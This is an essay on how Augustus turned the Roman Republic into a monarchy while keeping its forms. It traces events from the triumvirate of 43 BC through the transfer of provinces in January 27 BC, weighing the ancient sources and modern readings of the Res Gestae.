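# The Augustan Settlement: How Rome Became a Monarchy While Keeping Its Republican Forms

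## How the Roman Republic worked and what its end could mean

"The Augustan settlement" is the modern name for the powers that the Roman Senate and people granted to Augustus in 27 BC and again between 23 and 19 BC. Historians call him Octavian when writing about the years before January 27 BC, when he received the name Augustus. He had won the last of a long series of civil wars at Actium in 31 BC, and he remained supreme until he died in AD 14. The system of rule he founded lasted about three centuries. Historians call it the Principate, from *princeps* ("first citizen"), a term of respect that Augustus liked but that was never the title of an office.

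Many republican institutions continued under Augustus. Romans still elected consuls every year, the Senate met and passed decrees, the assemblies voted on bills, and praetors sat in the courts. Augustus claimed to have handed the state back to the Senate and people. Yet according to Lane (2026), in *The Death of the Roman Republic?*, a lecture on the rival dates for the Republic's end, most scholars think the decisive change from Republic to Empire happened under him, though they disagree about exactly when and how.

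### Who could command, pay, appoint and refuse

By tradition the Romans drove out their last king in 509 BC and gave his powers to two consuls, whom they replaced every year. Modern scholars distrust much of that story, but it reflects a principle that Romans took seriously, that senior magistrates should have colleagues and serve limited terms. The consuls held *imperium*, the power of command, especially over soldiers, which Roman law gave to senior magistrates and governors. They led armies, summoned the Senate and put bills to the people, and each could obstruct the other. The praetors also held imperium. By about 80 BC there were eight of them, and they spent most of their year running the courts. Quaestors, young men at the start of a career, looked after money. In an emergency a consul could name a dictator, who commanded without an equal and by custom resigned when he had done the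 job, or after six months at most.

A commander used his imperium in a province (*provincia*), a word that first meant a task, such as a particular war, and later an overseas territory. As the empire grew and there were too few magistrates to govern it, the Senate, and sometimes the assemblies, extended the commands of consuls and praetors whose year in office had ended, and these men governed the provinces. A governor had no colleague in his province.

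The ten tribunes of the plebs, whom the ordinary citizens (the plebs) elected each year, had the strongest power to block the acts of others. A single tribune could veto a bill, a decree of the Senate or the act of a magistrate, and could step in to protect an individual. He could also convene the Senate and propose laws. The plebs had sworn to defend the tribunes, so anyone who laid hands on one committed a religious offence. But the veto applied only in the city and for about a mile around it, so no tribune could use it against a governor in Spain or Syria.

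Only the people, voting in assemblies, could elect magistrates and make laws. They voted yes or no on bills the presiding magistrate put before them, and could not propose or amend bills themselves. They voted in blocs, and only in person at Rome, which favoured the well-off. In the assembly that elected the consuls, the richest class and the cavalry together held 98 of the 193 votes until a reform in the later third century BC reduced their share.

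The Senate consisted of several hundred former magistrates who normally sat for life. It could not legislate, and its decrees were formally advice to the magistrate who had asked for it, but it assigned provinces, dealt with foreign states and controlled the treasury. According to Polybius, a Greek historian who lived in Rome in the second century BC, the quaestors could pay out nothing without a decree of the Senate, except to the consuls (passage reprinted in NovoScriptorium's *The Roman Constitution*, 2020). A consul on campaign could punish anyone under his command and spend what he thought fit.

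In the extract on Columbia University's site, Polybius describes Rome's constitution as so evenly mixed that he doubts whether a native could have said if it was a despotism, an aristocracy or a democracy. The answer depended on which part of the government one looked at. A consul in the field seemed to have absolute power, but Polybius argues in the National Constitution Center's *The Histories, Book 6* that the consul still needed the support of the people and the Senate. The Senate could withhold grain, clothing and pay, and could replace him when his year in office ended.

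This check worked only on a general who needed supplies from Rome and whose soldiers would accept his replacement. By the first century BC, some generals raised money from their provinces instead, and their veterans looked to them rather than to the Senate for land on discharge.

### Law and custom

Rome had no written constitution. It relied on agreed procedures hardened by tradition, the *mos maiorum* or "way of our ancestors", according to Fagan's *Augustus*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of Roman emperors. Statutes settled particular points. A law of 287 BC made the resolutions of the plebeian assembly binding on every citizen, a law of 180 BC regulated careers in public office, and others introduced the written ballot. The Senate's control of money, foreign affairs and military commands rested mostly on custom. Magistrates deferred to the Senate partly because a consul served for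 one year and then spent the rest of his life among senators.

Custom left room to adapt, but as Hodgson (2013) points out in *'Without Body or Form'*, a doctoral thesis on the Roman idea of public affairs, it also left no formal means of stopping a quarrel once someone broke the accepted practice. Written law did not solve this problem. In 148 BC the popular general Scipio Aemilianus stood for the aedileship, a middling office, but was elected consul because the crowd wanted him and won him an exemption from the law of 180 BC.

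In the Roman view, a law passed by a popular assembly overrode earlier laws and precedents, so an assembly could lawfully give one man a command of any size for any length of time. The yearly offices held in pairs had no special legal protection. A politician with enough votes could therefore dismantle the Republic by legal steps, and the legality of a step is weak evidence that it left the Republic intact.

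The rules could also conflict. In 44 BC the Senate assigned Macedonia to the consul Mark Antony. A tribune's law then gave him Cisalpine Gaul, the rich region around the Po, which was much nearer to Rome but already had a governor. The governor refused to leave, and the Senate backed him. Each side could cite a legal authority and had an army, and no court could decide between them.

That dispute fell in the middle of the civil wars. In 49 BC Julius Caesar, the conqueror of Gaul, went to war with his rival Pompey, and by 45 he had beaten all his opponents. He became dictator for life, and on 15 March 44 a group of senators killed him. His will named his great-nephew Octavian as his adopted son and chief heir. Octavian was eighteen and held no important office. He recruited perhaps 10,000 of Caesar's veterans and obtained a lawful command from a Senate that wanted help against Antony. He then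 turned on the Senate, marched on Rome with eight legions and became consul. Late in 43 he joined Antony and a third general, Lepidus, in the triumvirate, a legally sanctioned emergency magistracy. In 42 Antony and Octavian defeated Caesar's killers at Philippi in Macedonia. Octavian later pushed Lepidus aside, beat Antony and the Egyptian queen Cleopatra at Actium in 31 BC, and took Egypt the next year, after which no rival army remained.

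### What *res publica* meant

The English word "republic" comes from the Latin *res publica*, but the Latin meant the public business, or public property, of a community. Hodgson collects evidence that under the Republic the phrase did not name a type of constitution. Caesar wrote of Gallic peoples managing their own *res publica*, and the historian Sallust wrote that the early kings of Rome had advanced it. Cicero, the leading orator of Caesar's day, wrote a dialogue on the subject. In the translation on the website Attalus, his main speaker explains that when one man holds supreme authority, we call him a king and this form of state a kingship. He counts kingship as one kind of *res publica*, alongside the rule of a few and the rule of the people. According to Hodgson, the sense "a state free from one-man rule" appears only under the emperors, when people had something to contrast it with.

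A Roman of the 20s BC who said that the *res publica* had survived or been restored might have meant only that the courts were open, the magistrates were in office and the killing had stopped. He was not necessarily denying that one man ruled.

The phrase *res publica* was not quite neutral. Cicero defined it as the property of the people, and later in the same dialogue his speaker concludes that where a tyrant rules there is no *res publica* at all. Caesar, according to his biographer Suetonius, called it a mere name without body or form. Moatti (2015) thinks he was right about his own time, when the *res publica* had become an abstraction that politicians could invoke to call citizens to arms or brand their opponents as enemies.

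### Three questions about an end

The question "When did the Republic end?" combines three questions that need separate answers. The first is about effective control, the ability to get an outcome even when others with formal authority object. The second is about formal authority, an office or body's right, under law or custom, to decide. The third is about recognition, which comes when the people affected understand that effective control has moved.

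Different meanings of "the end" can give dates years apart, as an invented example shows. A town library has an elected board of seven, and its charter gives the board the right to hire the director. One donor pays most of the bills. In 2001 the board votes to replace the director, but backs down when the donor threatens to withdraw his money. In 2006 it amends the charter, by a proper vote, so that the donor's foundation names the director from then on. Elections to the board continue. In 2013 a newly elected member asks why the agenda never contains anything important, the local newspaper takes up the story, and people in the town begin to say that the board has lost the library. The donor had effective control by 2001, his foundation gained formal authority in 2006, and the public recognized the change in 2013, so any single date would leave something out.

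Somebody tested the donor's power in 2001, but he may have had it since 1995, while the board happened to want what he wanted. Effective control can be seen only when a person with the right to decide tries to use that right against it, and such tests are rare under a ruler whom few people care to cross. The quarrels in which a senator, a general or a crowd tried to refuse Augustus are therefore better evidence than long stretches of agreement.

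Scholars often use different criteria to date the end of the Republic. Lane lists several dates that involve Caesar, among them his victories in the civil war in 48 and 45 BC. These dates mainly concern effective control. She also quotes a timeline in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* in which the Republic "officially" ended in 23 BC, when the Senate gave Augustus new powers. That date concerns formal authority, and Lane rejects it as too simple.

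On whether Romans recognised the change, she cites the historians Robert Morstein-Marx and Nathan Rosenstein, who hold that the Republic never fell but changed in small, mostly imperceptible steps. They find no reasonably clear statement that the new order was a monarchy before the philosopher Seneca, in the middle of the first century AD, and no author before Tacitus who plainly uses *res publica* for the time before the emperors. But vocabulary is a rough gauge of what people had noticed. Around AD 10 the poet Ovid, whom Augustus had banished, wrote that "Caesar is the *res publica*". Lane reports that Hodgson reads the line as wordplay, in which Augustus is the public's property and Ovid therefore owns a share of him. Readers would have needed to know who was in charge to understand the joke.

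### The witnesses and their distance from events

Six ancient authors supply most of the written evidence, and only two of them were adults when Octavian won at Actium.

| Author | Who he was | When he wrote | Years after 27 BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augustus, *Res Gestae* | The ruler himself | Final text AD 13–14 | About 40 |
| Strabo | Greek geographer | Under Augustus and Tiberius, until about AD 23 | Up to 50 |
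| Velleius Paterculus | Army officer under Tiberius, Augustus's successor | AD 30 | 56 |
| Tacitus | Senator and consul | *Annals*, about AD 110–120 | About 140 |
| Suetonius | Biographer and palace secretary | About AD 120 | About 145 |
| Cassius Dio | Greek senator and consul | About AD 200–230 | 225 or more |

The *Res Gestae* ("achievements") is Augustus's own summary of his career. Tiberius's son Drusus read it to the Senate in AD 14, and it was inscribed on bronze tablets outside Augustus's tomb in Rome. The tablets are lost, so modern editors work from three stone copies from what is now Turkey, the best of them on the walls of a temple in Ankara. The opening, in Livius' *Augustus, Res Gestae*, is typical of the text. Augustus says that at nineteen he raised an army on his own initiative and at his own expense, and used it to free the republic from the tyranny of a faction. Fagan describes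 this recruiting as essentially illegal until the Senate legitimised it. Augustus never names Antony or Caesar's killers. Cooley, in *Res Gestae Divi Augusti*, an edition with commentary, treats the text as a guide to the political ideology of the age and warns against reading it as an accurate narrative. It is the best source for how Augustus wanted people to describe his powers.

Strabo saw Augustan Rome and described Augustus's tomb. Velleius served the dynasty and wrote warmly about it. Lane counts him among the writers of Augustus's reign, but he dedicated his history to a consul of AD 30, sixteen years after Augustus's death. Tacitus had held office under the tyrannical emperor Domitian and looked for the roots of that tyranny in Augustus's reign, so he is sharp on servility and less interested in what the settlement did for people outside the Senate. Suetonius is valuable because he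 copied out source material, including letters of Augustus and Antony's insults against him. But he arranged his material by topic, and Cooley thinks any attempt to build a continuous story from him must fail.

Dio provides the only continuous narrative. He knew from the inside how the Senate worked in the third century, when nobody still doubted that Rome was a monarchy. Cooley finds him too influenced by that perspective and too eager to make Augustus a model ruler. Fagan gives the example of Dio's report that Caesar began to train the young Octavian as his successor from about 48 BC. Later emperors treated their heirs this way, but Caesar is unlikely to have done so in the middle of a civil war. When Dio explains what a grant of power to Augustus meant, he may likewise be describing what it had come to mean by his own day.

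Romans who lived through the change also wrote histories, but almost all of these are lost. They include Livy's account of these years and the histories of Asinius Pollio, a former consul who wrote on the civil wars, and Cremutius Cordus, who was condemned under Tiberius for praising Brutus and Cassius. Cooley repeats a remark by Titus Labienus, whose books the authorities burned late in Augustus's reign. Labienus once broke off a public reading, saying that the parts he was skipping "will be read after my death". The surviving record is therefore a poor basis for judging how Romans of the time understood the change, because the men most likely to write about it had reason to wait and their books did not last.

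## From the triumvirate to the cancelled edicts, 43 to 28 BC

On 27 November 43 BC an assembly in Rome passed the lex Titia, which created the triumvirate and set Octavian, Antony and Lepidus above every other magistrate for five years. This is the earliest event that can seriously be considered the end of the Republic. If it was, the Roman people ended the Republic themselves, in a vote held with soldiers around them.

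### The law and the death lists

The three men had agreed the terms beforehand. Appian's *Civil Wars*, a Greek account from the second century AD, describes how Octavian and Antony each drew up five legions on opposite sides of a river near Mutina, in northern Italy, and met on an islet in the middle after Lepidus had searched it. Over two days, the three agreed to hold a new magistracy with consular power, choose the yearly magistrates for the next five years, and divide the western provinces among themselves. Appian suspects that they avoided the word "dictator" because Antony had abolished the dictatorship. Cassius Dio's *Roman History* (46.55) adds that they agreed to manage all public business whether or not they told the Senate and people about it. Dio thought that each accepted only a share of the provinces to hide that they wanted the whole.

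They entered Rome on three successive days, each with a legion and a bodyguard. The tribune Publius Titius put the bill to an assembly surrounded by these troops, and it passed immediately. Bills normally required several weeks' notice, and this assembly did not usually create magistrates with imperium. Both irregularities were grounds for a legal objection, but no one was in a position to hear one.

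The law changed the answer to all four practical questions about power in Rome.

| | Under the ordinary rules | Under the lex Titia |
|---|---|---|
| Command | The Senate, or sometimes an assembly, assigned provinces | The triumvirs divided the provinces and outranked every governor |
| Pay | The Senate controlled the treasury | The triumvirs taxed and confiscated |
| Appoint | Assemblies elected magistrates | The triumvirs chose them, years ahead |
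| Refuse | Tribunes could veto, and a citizen could appeal to the people against a death sentence | Citizens had no appeal, and only another triumvir could realistically object |

The loss of appeal mattered at once, because the triumvirs began to publish lists of people to be killed, a practice called proscription. They had already sent men ahead to murder a dozen or more of their chief enemies, which caused a night of panic in the city. The consul Pedius hurried round with heralds to calm people. In the morning he published seventeen names as the only ones condemned and gave the state's guarantee that everyone else was safe. The triumvirs had not told him what they intended. He died the following night, of exhaustion according to Appian. Within days the triumvirs broke his guarantee, posting 130 more names on the night after the vote and soon another 150. Appian says that about 300 senators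 and 2,000 knights, the wealthy order that ranked below the senators, were condemned in all.

Appian also preserves a Greek version of the proscription edict. A free man who brought in a head received 25,000 drachmas. A slave received 10,000, his freedom and his master's rights as a citizen, and the triumvirs promised to keep the names of those they paid out of the records. They introduced themselves as men whom the people had chosen to put the republic in order, and they presented the lists as a kindness, arguing that without them angry soldiers might have killed many more. Some victims were enemies, but others were merely rich, and the triumvirs were short of money because Caesar's killers, Brutus and Cassius, were collecting the taxes of the East.

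Consuls, praetors and tribunes still took office after this, but they owed their places to the triumvirs. Dio mentions that the triumvirs once assigned the offices for eight years, ending with 31 BC. A consul chosen this way had the same formal authority as his predecessors, but he could use it only as long as none of the triumvirs objected. If a republic requires officials who can decide against the wishes of the powerful, 43 BC is a strong candidate for the end of the Roman Republic.

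One argument against this view is the precedent of the general Sulla. In 82 BC he obtained a dictatorship by a very similar law and also posted lists of people to kill. He then resigned, and for about thirty years afterwards the Romans held real elections and the Senate made real decisions. Emergency powers with a time limit can therefore deprive the ordinary offices of power without abolishing them, and what matters is whether the holders give the power back. Another argument is that three rulers are not a monarchy. Looking back on these years in *Roman History, 50*, Cassius Dio wrote that the Romans had lost their democratic government without yet having a monarchy in the strict sense. On his view, the Republic ended a decade or so before one-man rule began.

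### 32 BC: a commander in search of an office

The triumvirs' first term, under the lex Titia, ran until the end of 38 BC, and they then obtained a second term of five years. Most historians think this term expired on the last day of 33 BC, although some put it a year later. Suetonius's statement that Octavian was a triumvir for ten years fits the earlier date. Octavian had already forced Lepidus from office in 36. On the usual dating, Octavian began 32 BC with a large army but no magistracy, since he was not consul that year either.

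The two consuls, Domitius and Sosius, were Antony's men. On the first day of the year Sosius attacked Octavian in the Senate and would have moved a measure against him if a tribune, Nonius Balbus, had not vetoed it. The tribune's veto still had force, at least when it protected a man who commanded legions. Octavian, who had stayed out of town, now returned and summoned the Senate. He arrived with a guard of soldiers and of friends who had hidden daggers, and took a seat with the consuls. He spoke at length against Sosius and Antony and announced another meeting at which he would produce documents to prove his case. Nobody answered him. Before the second meeting both consuls slipped out of the city to join Antony. A good many senators followed, and Octavian claimed that he had sent them.

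At this meeting of the Senate, the consuls had the undisputed right to preside, but Octavian had effective control. Triumvirs had been entitled to summon the Senate and sit between the consuls, so he was acting as if his term had not run out. The consuls were best placed to say that it had, but they kept quiet and left.

One school holds that Octavian remained a triumvir until January of 27 BC. The full title of the office was "three-man commission for settling the republic", and on this view a commission appointed for a task lasted until its holder resigned or the people removed him, even if the five years set by law had passed. It took a formal act to remove Lepidus. Antony also seems to have thought he still held an office, because in 32 he swore to his soldiers that he would lay it down within two months of victory (friends persuaded him to make it six).

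*Documenti vecchi e nuovi su Ottaviano Augusto*, a chapter in an Italian book on Augustus and the imperial state, argues the opposite. It points out that nobody voted to extend the triumvirate, and that Octavian himself, and later Tacitus, treated the consulship as the legal basis of his position once he had given up the name of triumvir. The consulship explains his position well from 1 January 31 BC, when he became consul for the third time, and he held the office every year after that until 23. But there is no agreed legal basis for his power in 32, when he drove out the consuls and prepared for what Dio considered the largest war anyone had yet fought.

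Octavian learned from two deserters where Antony had deposited his will, seized it, and read it aloud to the Senate and then to an assembly. Dio calls this a most lawless act but says nobody blamed him for it because of what the will contained. It left large gifts to Antony's children by Cleopatra and asked that he be buried in Alexandria. The Romans cancelled Antony's coming consulship and stripped him of his authority. They declared war on Cleopatra alone, so the war was formally a foreign one.

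In chapter 25 of the *Res Gestae* (*The Deeds of the Divine Augustus*), Augustus claims that all of Italy then voluntarily swore allegiance to him and demanded him as leader in the war, and that the provinces of Gaul, Spain, Africa, Sicily and Sardinia did the same. He adds that more than 700 senators served under his standards.

The oath was no legal substitute for imperium, since no assembly voted on it and it gave Octavian no right to levy troops or judge cases. But it bound people to him personally, much as a soldier's oath bound him to his general, and unlike an office it had no expiry date. It also let him say that he led because the country had asked him to. That claim could not be checked against any statute, which helped him because the statute granting his powers as triumvir had probably lapsed.

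"Voluntarily" is somewhat exaggerated. Dio agrees that there was enthusiasm and reports that both sides sealed their alliances with oaths, but he also says that Octavian won over the towns where Antony had settled veterans partly through fear and partly through favours. To pay for the war, Octavian demanded a quarter of free landholders' yearly income and an eighth of the property of former slaves who had 200,000 sesterces or more. The freedmen rioted and burned buildings until troops put them down, and the landholders, who had been close to rebellion, then paid. Some of the 700 senators were with Octavian because he did not trust them at home. Before he sailed, he gathered all the influential ones at the port of Brundisium, both to show the world how many Romans supported him and to stop them from starting a revolt behind his back.

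### Actium and Alexandria

The fleets met off Actium, in north-western Greece, on 2 September 31 BC. Antony and Cleopatra escaped to Egypt, and Antony's land army, which was retreating towards Macedonia, went over to Octavian without a fight. Cassius Dio, in *Roman History, 51*, says he gives the exact date, against his usual practice, because Octavian held all the power alone for the first time that day and the years of his reign should be counted from it. Romans of Dio's own day counted that way, but no Roman in 31 BC is likely to have noted the day as the start of a reign. Dio's claim that Octavian held sole power is nearly right as a description of who controlled the armies.

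After Actium, Octavian still had trouble with his own side. He absorbed most of Antony's soldiers into his legions, sent home the men over military age without a reward, and scattered the rest. Veterans who had won the battle for him began to mutiny, so he crossed to Italy in midwinter. Nearly the whole Senate travelled to Brundisium to greet him, apart from the tribunes and two praetors who had orders to stay in Rome. He paid off the veterans with cash and with land taken from Italian communities that had backed Antony. He also made a show of auctioning his own property to raise money, but nobody dared to bid.

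Meanwhile two friends, his best general Agrippa and the knight Maecenas, who never held a magistracy, looked after Italy for him. Octavian gave both men copies of his seal and let them open his letters to the Senate, change whatever they liked and reseal them. The Senate still received proper letters from the consul, but it could not know who had written them.

The following year Octavian invaded Egypt. Antony's commander in North Africa had already refused to receive Antony and executed soldiers who protested, and one of Octavian's officers took over that army. Outside Alexandria Antony won a cavalry skirmish but lost the infantry battle that followed, and then Cleopatra's ships deserted. Antony and Cleopatra both killed themselves. Octavian used Egypt's treasure to pay his debts to his soldiers. After the summer of 30 BC, no rival had an army in the Roman world or the money to raise one.

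Effective control passed to one man between September 31 BC and August 30 BC, a narrower range than any legal date gives. The lex Titia had moved control from the Senate and people to three men, and two campaigns reduced the three to one. Octavian still had to settle what his position would be called and on what terms others would hold office under him.

### The sixth consulship

In 28 BC Octavian was consul for the sixth time, with Agrippa as his colleague, and he set about governing by the established rules. According to Cassius Dio (*Roman History, 53.1*), he handed Agrippa the bundles of rods that attendants carried before a consul. Consuls had traditionally taken turns with these each month to show that neither outranked the other. At the end of the year he took the customary oath. He and Agrippa also revised the membership of the Senate and held a census, the first completed in 42 years,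 which counted 4,063,000 citizens.

Each of these acts was traditional, but not all of them show Octavian giving up power. Agrippa was his oldest ally and owed him everything, so sharing the rods with him did not test Octavian's willingness to share power with a rival. Revising the Senate meant deciding who would sit in it. Octavian also kept spending money. *Settlement of 28-27 BC*, Győri's collection of the main ancient sources with notes, summarises Dio's account of how he subsidised the treasury, gave out grain, put up buildings and gave money to some of the senators that year. A Senate whose members took his money was in a weak position to refuse him.

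The most striking act was an edict that, according to Dio, abolished the many illegal and unjust orders Octavian had issued during the civil wars, especially as a triumvir. It was to take effect at the end of the year. Tacitus also records this in his *Annals*, writing that Octavian, "secure in his power", cancelled what he had ordered as triumvir and gave the Romans laws under which to enjoy peace and a *princeps*.

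Octavian could not have risked cancelling everything the triumvirs had done, because that would have thrown into doubt the farm of every veteran who lived on confiscated land. Dio's wording covers only the illegal and unjust measures, but leaves open who was to sort them from the rest. It is also unclear what authority Octavian had to cancel them. Győri treats as uncertain whether he issued the edict as consul or as triumvir, and the answer depends on the puzzle of 32 BC. If his triumviral powers were still in force, he was using them to undo their own results. If they had lapsed, a consul was annulling a decade of public acts on his own authority, without a law. Under either reading one man decided which acts of the past ten years had been unlawful, and the edict is both a sincere retreat from emergency rule and good evidence of how much he controlled.

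A gold coin of the same year advertised the policy. The front shows Octavian's head in a wreath, with his title as consul for the sixth time. The back shows him in a toga, sitting on a magistrate's chair and holding up a scroll from a box at his feet. The legend reads LEGES ET IVRA P. R. RESTITVIT. Győri lists only one surviving example, in the British Museum, which Rich and Williams published in 1999.

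The initials P. R. can stand for the genitive *populi Romani*, "of the Roman people", or the dative *populo Romano*, "to the Roman people". The sentence therefore means either "he restored the laws and rights of the Roman people", so that Octavian repaired a legal system the civil wars had damaged, or "he gave back laws and rights to the Roman people", so that he returned something he had been holding. An Italian study by Mantovani uses the genitive in its title. A calendar inscription from Praeneste, near Rome, favours the dative, since Győri translates it as recording that he restored the state to the Roman people. But the inscription also abbreviates the people to P. R., and modern editors have supplied the word for "state", so it cannot settle the matter. Velleius has another version of the same boast, in which force returned to the laws, authority to the courts and dignity to the Senate.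 This suits the genitive somewhat better, because the laws recover their strength and nobody hands them over to anybody.

*Iura* is also ambiguous, covering both the rights of citizens and the law that magistrates applied in court. In neither sense does Octavian claim to have restored elections or the Senate's control of the armies. The coin concerns law, which he had begun to restore, as promised, by 28 BC.

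### Six letters from Antioch

Some forty years later, Augustus described all this in one sentence of the *Res Gestae*. He wrote that in his sixth and seventh consulships, after ending the civil wars, he transferred the state from his own power to the control of the Senate and people. The inscription at Ankara has a gap in the phrase about his position before the transfer. Theodor Mommsen, the German historian of Roman law, filled it with *potitus*, so that Augustus said he had "gained possession of" everything by universal consent.

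*Potitus* is the past participle of a verb that Latin authors often used for seizing power by force. Francesco De Martino, a leading historian of the Roman constitution, argued that if Augustus wrote that he had made himself master of the state, he was admitting to acting outside the law, which irrefutably implied a coup d'état. On this reading, the handover described later in the sentence appears to be the return of power he had taken illegally.

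A few scholars were uneasy about *potitus*. Schönbauer, who worked from the Greek version, proposed the milder *compos*, "in control of". In *The Interpretation of Res Gestae Divi Augusti, 34. 1* (1951), Adcock thought this worth considering but otherwise saw very little doubt about the Latin. Krömer argued in 1978 for *potens*, "having power over", based on how Latin authors used the words. In 2003 Paula Botteri published a tiny piece of the copy from Antioch in Pisidia, in what is now southern Turkey. It bears six letters, TENS RE, which fit *potens rerum* and cannot belong to *potitus*. Costabile reads the first letter as an I and restores *potiens*, a rare present participle of the verb Mommsen had in mind, but this too would describe a state of affairs, not an act of seizure.

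In the corrected text, Augustus says that he had power over everything by everyone's agreement, but he does not say how he got it. Judaism and Rome's commentary on the passage, *Res Gestae Divi Augusti, chapter 34* (2022), concludes that he was making a general statement about his dominance after the civil wars, that no official decree had conferred this dominance on him, and that the only magistracy he held was the consulship.

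*Documenti vecchi e nuovi su Ottaviano Augusto* goes further. Without the confession, it argues, historians should give up the idea of a coup, whose date they have never agreed on, variously placing it in 43, 36, 32 and 27 BC. They should think instead of a long transition in which no single act was decisive. The point about dates is fair, but the march on Rome, the death lists and the daggers in the Senate rest on other evidence, and correcting one word in Augustus's own account of himself does not weaken it.

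The new reading is less innocent than it sounds. *Potens* is related to *potentia*, which the chapter shows Cicero regularly used for domination that rested on force, as opposed to the respect that a statesman earned. The Greek version, which eastern readers saw, also keeps a trace of the event. Taken literally, it describes Augustus as "having become" master of all affairs, in accordance with his fellow citizens' prayers. The correction arguably makes the sentence more candid. Augustus no longer admits to having taken power, but he states flatly that he had power over everything at a time when no law or office could account for that much.

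The universal consent is harder to identify. It cannot simply be the oath of 32 BC, because the consuls and many senators had gone over to Antony. Helmut Berve argued in 1936 that it must refer to the period after Actium, by which time those who might have withheld their agreement were dead, pardoned or in Octavian's pay. The mention of two consulships spreads the transfer over 28 and 27 BC. The edict and the coin date from 28, but Augustus did not offer the provinces and their legions to the Senate until 13 January 27.

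## The transfer of powers in January 27 BC

On 1 January 27 BC Octavian became consul for the seventh time, again with Agrippa as his colleague. His edict against the unlawful measures of the civil wars had just taken effect, but he still controlled the provinces and the legions in them. On 13 January he told the Senate that he was giving them back. By the end of 16 January he had the name Augustus and a ten-year command over provinces that contained most of the army.

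### The sessions of 13 and 16 January

Only Cassius Dio describes the transfer from beginning to end. In his account, Octavian told his closest friends in the Senate what he intended, then read a speech to the full Senate. In *Roman History*, 53.4, Dio has him list his advantages, including loyal troops, money, allies and a public that wants him in charge. Octavian then gives up his office and hands back "the army, the laws, and the provinces".

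Dio composed Octavian's speech himself, as ancient historians usually did. Ancient Roman History 31-14's *From Octavian to Augustus*, a commentary on a teaching website, assumes that detailed reports of so important a speech reached later writers. But in Foster's translation, *Dio's Rome, Volume 4* (1905), Octavian boasts that Julius Caesar refused the monarchy when the Romans offered it, and that he himself holds it and is laying it aside. Senators had killed Caesar because they thought he was making himself king, so his heir is unlikely to have called himself a monarch in the Senate.

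According to Dio, the few senators who knew the plan applauded. Some of the others believed Octavian and some suspected a trick, but hardly anyone dared to show what they thought. They shouted for one-man rule during and after the speech, until they appeared to have forced it on him. Dio adds that some of them meant it, because they blamed the republican constitution for the civil strife.

Dio's explanation of the senators' silence is plausible, though he was writing more than two centuries later and cannot have known what they privately thought. A senator who spoke in favor of accepting the resignation would have put himself in danger if it was insincere and gained little if it was sincere, since the soldiers' loyalty to Octavian did not depend on a vote. The shouting is therefore weak evidence either that the Senate consented or that Octavian had fooled it.

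According to Dio, one of the first votes after this gave Octavian's bodyguard twice the pay of other soldiers. In Cary's translation Octavian secured the decree, while in Foster's the senators saw to it. Dio treats this as the point when Octavian began to establish a monarchy in earnest. *From Octavian to Augustus* suggests that the detail struck Dio because he knew the guard as the enforcers of later tyrants. No earlier surviving writer mentions the vote, though records could at least preserve a decree, unlike the thoughts of the men who passed it.

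Texts from Augustus's lifetime and the years just after it support the main steps, but not the protests or the ten-year limit.

| Step | Earlier evidence | In Dio? |
|---|---|---|
| Octavian hands back the provinces | *Res Gestae*, Ovid, calendar from Praeneste | Yes |
| Senators protest and beg him to stay | None | Yes |
| He accepts a share of the provinces | Strabo | Yes |
| He accepts it for ten years | None (Strabo has "for life") | Yes |
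| The bodyguard's pay doubles | None | Yes |
| Oak crown and laurels | *Res Gestae*; the Praeneste calendar has the crown | Yes |
| Golden shield | *Res Gestae* | Not in his list of these honours |
| The name Augustus | *Res Gestae*, Ovid, Velleius, two calendars | Yes |

The dates come from publicly inscribed calendars. In Győri's translation, the partly restored entry from Praeneste dates the decree about the oak crown to 13 January. Calendars from Praeneste and from Cumae, near Naples, date the award of the name Augustus to 16 January. Ovid, in his poem on the Roman year, places both this award and the return of the provinces to the people on the 13th. The calendars are more reliable because towns used them to mark anniversaries, whereas Ovid was fitting two events into two lines of verse.

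No source dates Octavian's acceptance of provinces for himself, but Dio places it before the vote on the name, which leaves at most three days. Augustus omits it from chapter 34 of the *Res Gestae*, where he passes directly from handing over the state to the honours he received for doing so, and does not mention that he kept an army. Strabo writes that the country entrusted Augustus with the supervision of the empire and that he became master of war and peace for life. But Strabo wrote this under Tiberius, when he knew that the arrangement had lasted until Augustus died. The ten-year term that Dio reports fits better with the later votes to renew the grant.

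### The honours and the choice of a name

The Senate decreed laurels for the doorposts of Octavian's house and a crown of oak leaves above the door. Roman soldiers traditionally won the oak crown for saving a fellow citizen's life in battle. Cassius Dio (*Roman History* 53.16) says the laurels stood for victory over enemies and the oak for the rescue of citizens. Octavian received the oak crown fifteen years after he signed the proscription lists, which condemned Roman citizens to death. The Senate and people also gave him a golden shield, which hung in the Senate house, with an inscription praising his courage, clemency, justice and piety.

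Some senators wanted to call Octavian Romulus, because he had in a sense founded the city a second time. Munatius Plancus, a former consul and one of the two deserters who had told Octavian where to find Antony's will, proposed Augustus instead, and his motion passed. Suetonius attributes the idea of "Romulus" only to the senators. Dio says that Octavian himself badly wanted the name but gave it up when he saw that people suspected him of wanting to be king. Dio may be right, but this is another claim about a private wish.

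Romulus was Rome's first king, and the Romans had hated the word "king" for centuries. The name "Augustus" recalled him without the association with kingship. Suetonius reports the argument that Romans called places *august* when they had been consecrated by augurs, the priests who read the will of the gods in the flight of birds. He cites the early poet Ennius, who wrote that Rome was founded "by august augury". Greek speakers translated the name as *Sebastos*, "one to be revered".

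The name carried no legal power. It also had no colleague and no date of expiry, which no republican office could offer.

### Which provinces went to whom

Octavian took back only part of what he had offered. Cassius Dio lists the provinces he took and those left to the Senate and people (*Roman History* 53.12). The last column of the table shows where legions stood. Historians infer these positions from the campaigns of these years and from later evidence, since no surviving text gives them for 27 BC.

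| Provinces | Held by | Legions |
|---|---|---|
| Northern, eastern and western Spain (Tarraconensis, Lusitania) | Octavian | Yes |
| Gaul (Narbonensis, Lugdunensis, Aquitania, Belgica) | Octavian | Yes |
| Syria, with Phoenicia and Cilicia | Octavian | Yes |
| Egypt | Octavian | Yes |
| Cyprus | Octavian | None known |
| Africa and Numidia | Senate and people | Yes |
| Macedonia | Senate and people | Yes |
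| Dalmatia, the coast of Illyricum | Senate and people | Yes |
| Asia, Bithynia with Pontus (both in modern Turkey) | Senate and people | None known |
| Greece with Epirus, Crete with Cyrene | Senate and people | None known |
| Sicily, Sardinia | Senate and people | None known |
| Baetica (southern Spain) | Senate and people | Uncertain |

Dio admits that he lists the provinces as they were in his own day, when each had its own governor, and that Rome at first governed them in groups of two or three. Baetica may be an example. Unlike Dio, Győri counts it among Augustus's provinces in 27 BC, which would make sense if all of Spain was still under one man.

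According to Dio, Octavian justified the division by saying that the Senate should enjoy the best part of the empire without fear while he took on the hardship and danger. Dio believes that he really wanted the senators unarmed, so that "he alone had arms and maintained soldiers".

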